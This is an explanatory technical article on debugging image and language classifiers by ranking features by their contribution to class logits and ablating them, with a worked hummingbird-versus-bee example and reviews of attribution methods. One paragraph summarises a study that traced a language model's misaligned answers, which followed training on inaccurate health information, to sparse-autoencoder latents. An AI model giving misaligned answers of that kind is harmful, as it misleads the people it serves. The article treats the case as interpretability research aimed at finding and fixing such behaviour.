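# Ranking a Neural Network's Features by Class Contribution to Decide Which to Ablate When Debugging

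## The procedure and a small worked case

Ranking and ablating features is a way to debug a trained neural network. An image classifier computes many intermediate quantities, or features, and some respond to things nobody meant the network to use as evidence, such as a bird feeder for "hummingbird". When the network keeps making one kind of mistake, engineers can score each feature by how much it pushed the output toward the wrong class, ablate (switch off) the features with the highest scores, and measure the effect on every class. Researchers were running such experiments on image classifiers by 2018 and now also run them on language models, where a type of completion takes the place of a class.

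The worked case below is a three-feature version of a real mistake involving feeders. ImageNet, a large photo collection that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, has a hummingbird class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 15% of that class's training photos contain a feeder and another 15% contain part of one. Four ImageNet classifiers labeled photos of feeders with no hummingbird in them as "hummingbird". Some of those photos showed bees on the feeder, and "bee" is itself an ImageNet class.

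### From image to logits

An image classifier splits into two parts. A long stack of layers turns the image into a list of numbers (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a widely used image network), and one final layer combines those numbers into a raw score for each class, the logit. The class with the highest logit is the answer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, built a debugging method on this split, because the final layer is only a weighted sum. For class $k$,

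$$z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j + b_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ (the value it takes on this image), $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects it to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias.

Here, "feature" means any internal quantity that someone can score and alter, not just one of those last 2,048 numbers. It can be a neuron, the output of a filter, a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder, which is a small extra network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses only the final list of numbers. It draws a distinction that the rest of the field has found useful, between core features, which respond to something that is always part of the object, and spurious features, which respond to something that tends to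 appear alongside it.

### Contribution, and three numbers that resemble it

Each term $w_{kj}a_j$ in the sum is the class contribution of feature $j$ to class $k$ on that image. The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the logit, so no estimation is needed at the final layer. A feature's mean contribution over a class is its mean activation on that class's images times its weight. Singla and Feizi ranked features by this product, which *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes as the average contribution of a feature to a class logit.

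Activation alone is a poor substitute for contribution, because a strongly active feature with a negative weight lowers the class's score. This also happens in hidden layers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured contributions in the hidden layers of ResNet-50, where activations can't go below zero, and found many active units with a negative effect on the output. The researchers also grouped channels (the outputs of whole filters) by patterns of either contribution or activation, then ablated the top channels for a class. They had to ablate fewer channels to stop the network from recognizing the class when they grouped by contribution.

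Ranking by weight size has the opposite problem, because a large weight contributes nothing on an image where the feature is inactive. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of a network's weights with the 10% whose removal changed accuracy most. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They removed single weights, though, and a feature usually involves many, so the result is more a reason for caution about magnitude in general than a measurement of features.

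Then there is class selectivity, which compares how active a feature is on one class with how active it is on the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, defined it as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

with $\mu_{\max}$ the feature's mean activation on its most active class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its mean on all other classes. A feature that averages 1.5 on one class and 0.3 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.67. No weight appears in the formula, so the number would be the same if the final layer ignored the feature completely. Morcos and colleagues found that ablating highly selective units did no more damage to a network overall than ablating unselective ones, although Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in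 CNNs via Ablation*, showed that heavy damage to single classes can hide behind a tiny overall change.

Selective features can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-2, an early, small language model, must choose the correct one of two names. The experimenters took the features most selective for particular names. Ablating one of them cut the correct name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating fifteen at once only reduced the average lead from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still got 98.4% of prompts right.

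### The loop

The procedure has six steps, and in practice people go round it more than once.

1. Describe the fault: which inputs go wrong, and which wrong answer comes out. "Bees at feeders come out as hummingbirds" is a usable description, and "bee accuracy is low" isn't.
2. Choose a target set, the examples whose behaviour should change, and a reference set, the examples whose behaviour should stay the same.
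3. Pick an output to score, and rank the features by their contribution to it on the target set.
4. Ablate the top suspects, which means replacing each one's value (or the weights that compute it) so that it no longer carries information about the input.
5. Measure the effect on each class separately, including classes that seem to have nothing to do with the fault.
6. Check the diagnosis. Other features might have fixed the error equally well, or the suspect might respond to something other than what its top images suggest.

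Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) turned the second step into a formal condition in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They scored the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. An edit counts as effective if the average absolute change in the margin is at least some $\delta$ on target examples and at most some small $\epsilon$ on reference examples. Because both conditions use averages, an edit can meet them and still make the network misclassify some reference images it previously got right.

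The fifth step regularly produces unexpected results. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in a music-genre experiment, ablating 26 neurons specific to "classical" and "jazz" improved performance on "country" and "pop", probably because those neurons had been causing the network to mislabel some country and pop tracks.

The loop needs only small changes for a language model. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied an OpenAI model that sometimes gave misaligned answers after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of completions, with one misaligned completion and one not misaligned for the same prompt in each pair. They then ranked latents by how much more each contributed to the misaligned completion. A latent scores highly only if it is active on the prompt and can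 push the output toward that completion. They tested the top 100 by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a latent's direction while the model runs. Steering changed the behaviour for more of these latents than for latents chosen for a large difference in activation.

### Three features and a bee

Take a classifier with two classes, no bias, and three features: wing, feeder and stripes.

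| | Wing | Feeder | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for hummingbird | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Weight for bee | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Mean activation on hummingbird images | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mean contribution to hummingbird | 3.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Activation on a bee at a feeder | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Contribution to hummingbird minus bee, same image | 0.5 | 3.25 | −3.5 |

Nothing looks badly wrong in the class average. The wing feature supplies most of the hummingbird logit, as it should, and the feeder feature ranks second with a much smaller contribution.

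Now the fault. On a photo of a bee at a feeder, the hummingbird logit is 0.4 + 3.75 − 1.0 = 3.15 and the bee logit is −0.1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 2.90. The network answers "hummingbird", by 0.25. To find out why, score the gap between the two logits, because the gap is what decides the answer. Each feature's contribution to the gap is its activation times the difference between its two weights:

$$d_j = (w_{\text{hummingbird},j} - w_{\text{bee},j})\, a_j$$

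This gives 0.5 for the wing, 3.25 for the feeder and −3.5 for the stripes, which add up to the network's error of 0.25. The feeder ranks first. The ranking has to keep the sign because the stripes, which have the largest contribution in magnitude, are evidence for "bee", and ablating them would increase the error to 3.75.

Setting the feeder to zero corrects the error, leaving −0.60 for hummingbird against 2.40 for bee. The gap moved by exactly 3.25, the feeder's contribution, because the final layer only adds. This isn't guaranteed for features in hidden layers, since later layers can respond to the change in complicated ways. Zero is a convenient choice here because the feeder feature would presumably be zero on a photo with no feeder. In a real network, zero may not represent a feature's absence, and other replacement values may suit better. Shah and colleagues caution that ablation shifts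 the network's activations away from their normal range rather than truly removing a component.

The repair causes a new error on a photo of a hummingbird mostly hidden behind the feeder, where the activations are 0.1, 1.5 and 0.1. The intact network classified this photo correctly, with logits of 2.35 for "hummingbird" and 0.50 for "bee", almost entirely because of the feeder feature. Setting that feature to zero reduces the logits to 0.10 and 0.20, so the answer becomes "bee".

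| Logits, hummingbird / bee | Intact | Feeder at zero | Wing at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee at a feeder | 3.15 / 2.90 | −0.60 / 2.40 | 2.75 / 3.00 |
| Average over hummingbird images | 4.10 / −0.34 | 2.90 / −0.50 | 1.10 / 0.41 |
| Mostly hidden hummingbird | 2.35 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 2.15 / 0.55 |
| Clear hummingbird, no feeder (1.5, 0, 0.1) | 2.90 / −0.50 | 2.90 / −0.50 | −0.10 / 0.25 |

The last column shows that ablating the wing feature also fixes the bee photo. The network was wrong by only 0.25, so removing any feature that contributes more than that to the gap will flip the answer, and the wing contributes 0.5. The hidden hummingbird also stays correctly labeled. The wing is the network's only legitimate reason to answer "hummingbird", yet the first three rows alone would make it look like the better feature to remove. The fourth row shows that without the wing, the network labels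 a plain hummingbird in flight as a bee. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence about the cause, especially when the original error was narrow. The size of the change (3.25 against the wing's 0.5) and results on a varied reference set are better evidence.

### Which examples, which output, and what the repair costs

The feeder's rank depended on the examples, coming second across hummingbird images and first on the misclassified photo. Neuhaus and colleagues saw something similar in an ImageNet classifier, where none of the five neurons with the highest mean contribution to "hummingbird" picked out the feeder. Their method, which looks for directions along which contributions vary within the class, did find the feeder in the same network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because their method also combines neurons while the older ranking takes them one at a time.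 Still, I would expect an average to understate a feature that matters on a minority of a class's images.

The ranking also depended on which output was scored. On the same photo, scoring the bee logit alone puts the stripes first with 2.5, while the feeder contributes 0.5 and looks like mild support for the right answer. Only the gap between the logits shows that the feeder contributed far more to the wrong answer. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) traced a comparable confusion, a basketball photo labelled "volleyball", in a network whose logits are exact sums of concept contributions. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, so ranking by the "volleyball" logit alone could have made features that also supported "basketball" look suspect.

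Wong and colleagues applied the gap score to ImageNet, subtracting each feature's contribution to the true class from its contribution to the predicted one. Zeroing the top feature corrected 26% of one network's errors, 5,673 images in all (the paper's main text gives the share as over 30%). They chose a separate feature for each image and checked only whether that image was then classified correctly. This is good evidence that many errors depend on one feature, but it doesn't show how permanently zeroing that feature would affect the network's other predictions.

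Shah and colleagues measured the side effects. ResNet-50 had labelled a photo of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and they corrected the error by ablating 3 of its 22,720 filters. The average margin over other images did not change. The images whose margins moved most, in either direction, tended to show pen-like objects, so such images belong in the reference set. When they repaired every error in the validation set separately, the median loss in accuracy was 0.2% per repair.

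Cases like the hidden hummingbird also occur in real networks. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of all the spurious features they had identified, the accuracy of the network they had used to find them fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Several of the new errors were on classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where the object is often outside the cropped photo and the network had relied on the surroundings. They regard the lower accuracy as mostly a good sign, though it might only be a drawback for someone sorting holiday photos.

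## Ranking features at the final layer

The final layer is the easiest place to start because nothing comes after it. An engineer can predict the result of zeroing a feature by subtracting its contribution, without running the network again. The difficulty is choosing which few weights to look at, since ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at this layer and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes about two million weights.

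The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but they aren't the only exact way to divide it. Adding the same number to feature $j$'s weight for every class shifts all of an image's logits equally. The network's answers and probabilities stay the same, but the feature's contribution to each class changes. The difference between two logits is unaffected because the added number cancels. When ranking by one class's logit, subtracting each feature's average weight over all classes from its weights first can remove the ambiguity.

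### Weight, mean contribution, or contribution on the errors

Ranking by weight needs no images at all, which is its main attraction, but it ignores activation. In symbols, the mean contribution that Singla and Feizi ranked by is

$$\bar c_{kj} = w_{kj}\cdot\frac{1}{|J_k|}\sum_{x \in J_k} a_j(x)$$

Here $J_k$ is the set of training images that the network classifies as $k$, regardless of their labels. The average can therefore include misclassified images, but this seems to matter little, since Neuhaus and colleagues got the same top five features when they averaged over the images labeled $k$.

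The other option is to rank on the errors alone. An earlier method did this by choosing the features whose activations were most informative about whether the network would fail. Singla and Feizi rejected it because a network can classify a class correctly by relying on spurious features, which leaves few failures to learn from. For example, a standard ResNet-50 classified "drake" (a male duck) with 95.4% accuracy. Light noise over any of the spurious regions they had identified, such as the water, cut accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise over a core region, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6 points. A ranking built from the few misclassified drakes could easily have missed the water.

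When there is a known fault, though, the errors are the right place to look. The gap score that Wong and colleagues used picks out a suspect feature for each misclassified image. To test whether people could see what these features were responding to, they showed annotators 1,330 misclassified images without class names, each with two synthetic pictures. One picture showed what most activated the suspect feature, and the other showed what most activated the feature that most favored the true class. Annotators judged the suspect feature's pattern to be present in 71% of the images, and a better match than the true class's pattern in 60%. For a randomly chosen feature, the figures were 17% and 11%.

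Mean contribution is therefore better for auditing a class before anyone has reported a problem, and the gap score is better for explaining a reported problem.

### Refitting the layer to shorten the list

Whichever score is used, the list has to stop somewhere, and stopping at five or ten makes sense only if the features further down don't matter much. Wong and colleagues tested this in 2021, and they also built a final layer for which it is closer to being true. They froze the network up to the last layer, discarded the final weights and fitted new ones with a penalty that forces most of them to zero. The method is the elastic net, a standard tool in statistics. For a single numerical output $y$, it solves

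$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\ \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta+\beta_0-y\rVert_2^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right]$$

where $X$ holds the feature activations for $N$ images, $\beta$ the new weights and $\beta_0$ the bias. The first term measures how badly the layer fits the data. The bracket is the penalty, with $\lambda$ setting its strength and $\alpha$ the mix of its two parts. The part with absolute values, $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$, drives weights to exactly zero. The squared part makes strongly correlated features enter the model together, where otherwise one might stand in for the rest. For classification, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. The features are rescaled beforehand to have mean zero and variance one, so that a large weight can't simply be making up for a feature with a small range.

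The solver starts with $\lambda$ so large that every weight is zero and only the bias remains. It then lowers $\lambda$ in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. This produces a series of layers, from empty to dense. Computing them for ImageNet took about six hours on one graphics card. Wong and colleagues then chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best, which left 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048.

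The order in which features enter the path gives another ranking, because a feature that enters while the penalty is still strong is presumably important to the classifier's predictions. Wong and colleagues thought, from looking at visualizations, that the features entering earlier looked more like the object in question, but they did not measure this.

Short lists were tested by keeping only the $k$ features with the largest weights for each class, then keeping only the others. The table gives accuracy in percent. Places-10 has ten kinds of scene, and BERT is an early language model, used here to classify text into two categories.

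| Network and task | $k$ | Dense layer: all / top $k$ / rest | Sparse layer: all / top $k$ / rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 74.0 / 58.5 / 55.2 | 72.2 / 69.8 / 10.8 |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet | 10 | 77.1 / 72.4 / 48.8 | 73.5 / 73.5 / 0.9 |
| ResNet-50, Places-10 | 10 | 83.3 / 83.6 / 81.2 | 77.4 / 77.4 / 10.0 |
| BERT, sentiment | 5 | 91.5 / 53.1 / 91.3 | 90.4 / 90.4 / 50.9 |
| BERT, severely toxic comments | 5 | 71.5 / 50.0 / 50.1 | 67.6 / 50.0 / 50.0 |

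In the first row, the dense layer falls from 74.0% to 58.5% when it keeps only its top ten features per class, so a list of ten omits much of what the network uses. It still scores 55.2% without those ten, which is a bigger problem for debugging because someone could ablate every feature on the list and still have a working classifier. A feature that influenced the answer might therefore appear harmless to remove. The sparse layer scores 69.8% with only its top ten features, close to its full 72.2%, and only 10.8% without them.

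The sentiment classifier is a more extreme case. The five features with the largest weights do barely better than chance on their own, and removing them lowers the score by 0.2 points. An engineer who studied those five features would learn almost nothing about how the classifier works.

The pattern has exceptions. The wide ResNet's dense layer does fairly well with only its top ten features, and on Places-10 the top ten and the rest are each enough on their own, which suggests a lot of redundancy. Sparsity doesn't always make a short list sufficient either, as the last row shows. Because results vary, it is worth running the test on the network at hand before trusting a list of any length. The test needs only the stored final-layer activations and a little computation.

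One limitation is that the test ranked features by weight. A list ordered by contribution might hold up better, though there is a little evidence that it wouldn't always. *CI-CBM* (2026) describes an image classifier that learns new classes over time and whose final layer takes concepts as inputs. On one example image, the dense version gave the right answer, but each of the top-ranked concepts contributed only marginally and the remaining concepts together dominated. The short list therefore also missed most of the evidence when ranked by contribution, though only for a single image. The sparse version was slightly more accurate than the dense one on both datasets tested.

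### Whether people can use the shorter list

Wong and colleagues also ran a simulation study, in which people try to predict what a model will do from an explanation of it. They used a robust ResNet-50, meaning one trained on images slightly altered to fool it. Features in such networks tend to be easier to visualize. For each of 100 classes, annotators saw synthetic pictures of five features that the final layer used, along with their weights, but not the class name. They then chose which of three photos best matched. The right answer was the photo the model gave the highest probability of belonging to the hidden class.

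Annotators chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, where chance is 33%. When the right answer was a photo of some other class, they still scored 57% with the sparse layer, compared with 31% with the dense one, so they weren't simply recognizing the object.

The five features were a random sample of those with a weight above 5% of the largest, not the top five. The sparse layer had about 39 features per class in total, so five covered a reasonable share of them. The dense layer presumably had many more that qualified, so part of the gap may reflect how much of each layer the annotators saw. Letting people see a larger share is arguably the point of a sparse layer, but the study doesn't show that the dense layer's features are individually less intelligible.

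### The refitted layer is a different model

The refitted sparse layer has the same features as the original layer but different weights, so it can make different mistakes. A spurious feature that is prominent in one may be unimportant in the other. Findings from the sparse layer therefore need to be tested in the original model.

Wong and colleagues did this with a comment classifier that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. Identity words made up 43% of the words associated with the sparse layer's features for *non*-toxic comments, which suggested that the retraining had overshot. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse model's classification to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The same edit changed the original model's classification 62.2% of the time, so the diagnosis carried over with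 a somewhat smaller effect, even though the original model's dense weights had shown much less sign of the problem.

More recent methods for making the final layer sparse change the original network more. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) limits each class to five features. In the paper's experiments, Wong and colleagues' method reached 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet with the same limit, compared with 76.1% for the dense network. QPM reached 74.2% using only 50 features in total for all 1,000 classes. It solves an optimization problem to select the 50 features and assign five to each class, favoring features that correlate with the class and avoiding near-duplicates. It then retrains the rest of the network so that the features adapt to their assignments.

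The resulting features are very easy to rank because every weight is 0 or 1 and there is no bias. A feature's contribution is its activation, and the gap between two classes depends only on the features they don't share. In one such model, the only difference between "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" was a feature for the dog's head. When a photo of a Doberman didn't show the head, the model classified it as "Rottweiler", an error that a reader of the two feature lists might have predicted. But the retraining changes the features, so a QPM is of limited help in debugging the network it came from. It makes more sense for someone willing to deploy the QPM instead.

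### Principal components of the contributions

Neuhaus and colleagues left the network's weights alone and changed the unit of ranking from single neurons to directions. For class $k$, write the contributions of all $D$ final-layer features on image $x$ as one vector,

$$\psi_k(x) = \big(w_{k1}a_1(x),\ \dots,\ w_{kD}a_D(x)\big)$$

The logit is the sum of this vector's entries plus the bias, $z_k(x) = \langle \mathbf 1, \psi_k(x)\rangle + b_k$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and the angle brackets denote the dot product.

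Let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average of $\psi_k$ over the training images of class $k$. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the images differ most from this average. They are the eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_D$ of the covariance matrix

$$C = \sum_{x \in \text{class } k} \big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)^{T}$$

These directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Write $p_l(x)$ for how far image $x$ lies from the average along direction $v_l$. The image's whole deviation is then the sum of these steps:

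$$\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k = \sum_{l} p_l(x)\,v_l$$

Let $s_l$ be the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Adding up the entries on both sides turns the equation into a statement about the logit:

$$z_k(x) = \underbrace{\langle \mathbf 1,\bar\psi_k\rangle + b_k}_{\text{constant}} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = s_l\,p_l(x)$$

The constant is the class's average logit, and $\alpha_l(x)$ is component $l$'s contribution on this image. The equation is exact. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, but flipping it changes the sign of both $s_l$ and $p_l$, so $\alpha_l$ stays the same.

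The toy hummingbird classifier shows why this helps. Suppose the wing feature contributes 3.0 on every hummingbird image and the stripes contribute −0.1, while the feeder contributes 4.8 on a quarter of the images and nothing on the rest. Ranking by mean contribution places the wing well above the feeder, whose mean is 1.2. But only the feeder's contribution varies, so the first principal component points entirely along the feeder feature. The constant is 4.1, and the component adds 3.6 on images with a feeder and subtracts 1.2 on images without one, giving logits of 7.7 and 2.9. Sorting the images by $\alpha_1$ would put all the images with feeders at the top.

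In the real network, something like this probably explains why the feeder was missing from the five neurons with the highest mean contribution to "hummingbird". The top neurons also tend to duplicate each other. For "badger", three of the top five neurons had the same five images as their strongest examples. In the same network, Neuhaus and colleagues counted up to 28 matching pairs of images in a class for the top neurons, and at most 10 for the top components. The components are at right angles to each other, so a second one can't simply repeat the first, and this leaves more of the list for unusual groups of images.

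The method misses a feature that contributes equally on every image, because its contribution disappears into the constant. This is why the wing has no component in the toy example. The method would also miss a spurious feature present in every photo of a class, and the mean would be more useful for finding it. High variance also doesn't guarantee an effect on the logit. If two neurons vary in opposite directions by the same amount, $s_l$ is zero, and so is $\alpha_l$.

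Neuhaus and colleagues therefore added a second criterion to variance. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance. For each component, they started from a plain gray image and adjusted it to maximize $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten components whose synthetic images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder alone is probably enough to make the network answer "hummingbird".

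### How many spurious features there are

A person then looked through the ten components for each class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. That person marked 337 components as spurious, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them. Thirteen hours is not long for a search of 1,000 classes, and most of the work in a smaller audit would probably be computing the visualizations.

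Counts based on single neurons are higher. Singla and Feizi's first study covered 232 classes and found 160 spurious features among 1,160. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the study to every class and found 630 spurious features among 5,000, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five top features were spurious.

This comparison doesn't show that neurons are a better place to look for spurious features, because the studies used different methods. The earlier studies counted a feature as spurious if at least three of five crowd workers thought it responded to the background or to a separate object. Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful features, those that can trigger the class on their own. They required the synthetic image to show mainly something other than the object, the top training images to show the same thing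 consistently, and both labelers to agree. They also used a different network and looked at ten candidates per class instead of five.

The looser rule can also be inconsistent. For "groom", four of the top five neurons responded to nearly the same thing, but three were labeled spurious and one core by majority vote. The shorter list also includes features missing from the longer one. Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set of photos for 100 of their spurious features, each from a different class. The neuron ranking had found no spurious features for 46 of those classes.

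Both approaches stop at an arbitrary depth. Singla and Feizi found spurious features at every rank from one to five, with more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so there are presumably others below rank five. Candidates can also come from outside the network. *SpurLens* (2025) used the same 100 classes to look for spurious cues in language models that accept images, and had GPT-4 propose 32 candidates per class.

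### One neuron, many classes

With 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes, the classes have to share neurons. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found a neuron that seemed to respond to mountains. It was spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". A neuron is therefore spurious only relative to a class, and zeroing this one to debug "marmot" would also remove evidence for "volcano". A narrower option at the final layer is to zero only the weight that connects the neuron to "marmot".

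In Wong and colleagues' sparse layers, pairs of classes that shared more features also tended to be confused more often. For example, "pier" and "suspension bridge" were confused 16% of the time in one direction and 24% in the other. When a network misclassifies A as B, the features that both classes use are therefore sensible ones to inspect first.

Very compact layers make the sharing worse. With 50 features and five per class, each feature in a QPM serves 100 ImageNet classes on average, and 100 classes are unlikely to have one recognizable thing in common. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) split such features into separate concepts after training. For each feature, they took the correctly classified images of its classes and recorded how much of each channel in the earlier layers was active. They then grouped the images by these patterns, using a statistical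 criterion to choose the number of groups. They tested the method on QPMs trained on a mixture of bird and car photos, where many features ended up serving both. It separated the birds from the cars in all of those features.

Splitting also reduced false evidence for unlikely classes on ImageNet. When each model output a set of possible classes guaranteed to contain the right one 88% of the time, the sets were about a third smaller with split features. It is less clear whether splitting helps with debugging, because the method decides which of a feature's concepts is present in an image by finding which of the feature's classes has the highest logit. On a misclassified image, that may well be the wrong class, and the method will then report a concept that fits the mistake.

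## Ranking features in hidden layers

Unlike a final-layer feature, a hidden feature has no fixed weight for each class. Its activation passes through later layers, which usually include nonlinear functions such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), so its effect on a class's logit depends on other features' activations on the same image. Multiplying a hidden feature's activation by the next layer's weights measures its effect on that layer only.

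Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a tiny network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). To adapt it to the hummingbird case, suppose that two hidden features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both respond to feeders, and that a later layer caps their combined evidence for "hummingbird" at 1:

$$y = \min(1,\ h_1 + h_2) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - h_1 - h_2)$$

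The right-hand side produces the cap with a single ReLU. On a photo where both features equal 1, $y$ is 1. Setting either feature alone to zero leaves $y$ at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0.

The common scores disagree about this photo.

| Score | Value for each feature | Implied fall in $y$, one removed | Implied fall in $y$, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
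| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Regression over all four on-off combinations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Actual result | | 0 | 1 |

No row matches the actual result in both columns, and no score that is simply added across features could. A score of 0 is correct for removing one feature, but it could lead someone to rule out both and conclude that the network ignores feeders. A score of 0.5 is correct for removing both, but someone who removes only one will see no change and may conclude that the ranking was wrong. When removing a highly ranked feature has no effect, it is therefore worth checking whether another feature plays the same role before ruling the first one out.

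### Leave-one-out and the gradient

Leave-one-out is the most direct score. Ablate feature $j$, run the network again, and record the difference:

$$\text{LOO}_j = y(\text{intact}) - y(j\ \text{ablated})$$

This method measures the true effect of removing one feature, so it needs no further justification if only that feature will be removed. But it takes one forward pass (one run of the network) per feature per image, so scoring every filter in ResNet-50 on a single photo takes 22,720 passes. It also misses any feature whose removal other features compensate for.

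The gradient gives a much cheaper approximation. It measures how fast the output changes as the feature changes slightly, and multiplying it by the activation estimates the effect of taking the feature all the way to zero:

$$\text{GA}_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

At the final layer, the gradient of a class's logit with respect to a feature is the weight between them, so this score equals the class contribution from earlier. In hidden layers, one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the score for every feature.

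The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as the feature's activation falls to zero. If $y = \min(1, h)$ and $h = 2$, ablating the feature would reduce the output from 1 to 0, but its score is zero because the gradient at 2 is zero. The score can also be too large just above a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues considered a ReLU that stays at zero until its input exceeds 10. With an input of 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times activation gives the input a score of 10.01.

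These errors may be uncommon among the features that matter most on real images. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) ran Inception, an image classifier, on 100 ImageNet photos. For each photo, they ablated one at a time the ten filters that ranked highest on a given score, then compared the scores with the resulting drops in the top class's logit. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation alone.

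They considered the test biased toward the gradient, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. That is a fair objection if the aim is to find the best general measure of importance, but it matters less to an engineer who intends to remove one filter, since the test measures the effect of doing that. A more practical limitation is that the test covered only the top ten filters on each list, so it couldn't reveal filters that the gradient had wrongly scored near zero.

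### Integrated gradients

In the two-feature example, the gradient is zero only because the total is already above 1. At lower activations, each feature still affects $y$. Integrated gradients takes this into account by adding up gradients on the way from an uninformative baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden features and called the result conductance. If $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image, a feature's total conductance is

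$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Each step multiplies the output's sensitivity to the feature by the feature's change in that step. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise together from 0 to 1, each adds to $y$ until both reach 0.5. The gradient is zero after that, so each contributes 0.5 in total.

The original definition added up terms for individual pixels, which was so slow to compute that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation study to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that the definition is equivalent to integrated gradients on the hidden layer, which standard software can compute. In practice, a sum over perhaps 10 to 50 steps approximates the integral.

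Conductances within one layer add up to the output on the real image minus the output on the baseline. This gives hidden layers something like the exact sum available at the final layer. But the total is the same for every layer, so scores from different layers overlap. If a feature in an early layer feeds one in a later layer, adding their conductances counts some evidence twice. A narrow layer also divides the total among fewer features, which could push its features up a ranking that mixes layers. Ranking each layer separately avoids both problems.

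The path can also affect the ranking, because brightening an image steadily from black doesn't make all hidden features rise at the same rate. If $h_1$ reached 1 before $h_2$ started to rise, $h_1$ would get 1 and $h_2$ would get 0, even though the two are interchangeable in the formula. A different baseline might reverse their order. So if two features look redundant, an unequal split is weak evidence that only the higher-ranked one matters.

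A related score, internal influence, averages the gradient and leaves out the change in activation. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined it as

$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\right]$$

where $P$ is whichever set of inputs the user wants to explain: one image, a whole class, or the points on a path from a baseline. The output $y$ can be one class's score or the gap between two. When they scored "sports car" minus "convertible" in VGG16, an older image network, the top-ranked filter in one middle layer responded mostly to the car's roof, which is a sensible way to tell the two apart.

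A score that leaves out the change in activation can have the wrong sign. Suppose a feature falls from 0 at the baseline to −1 on the real image, and the output equals the feature. The feature has lowered the output by 1, so its conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1.

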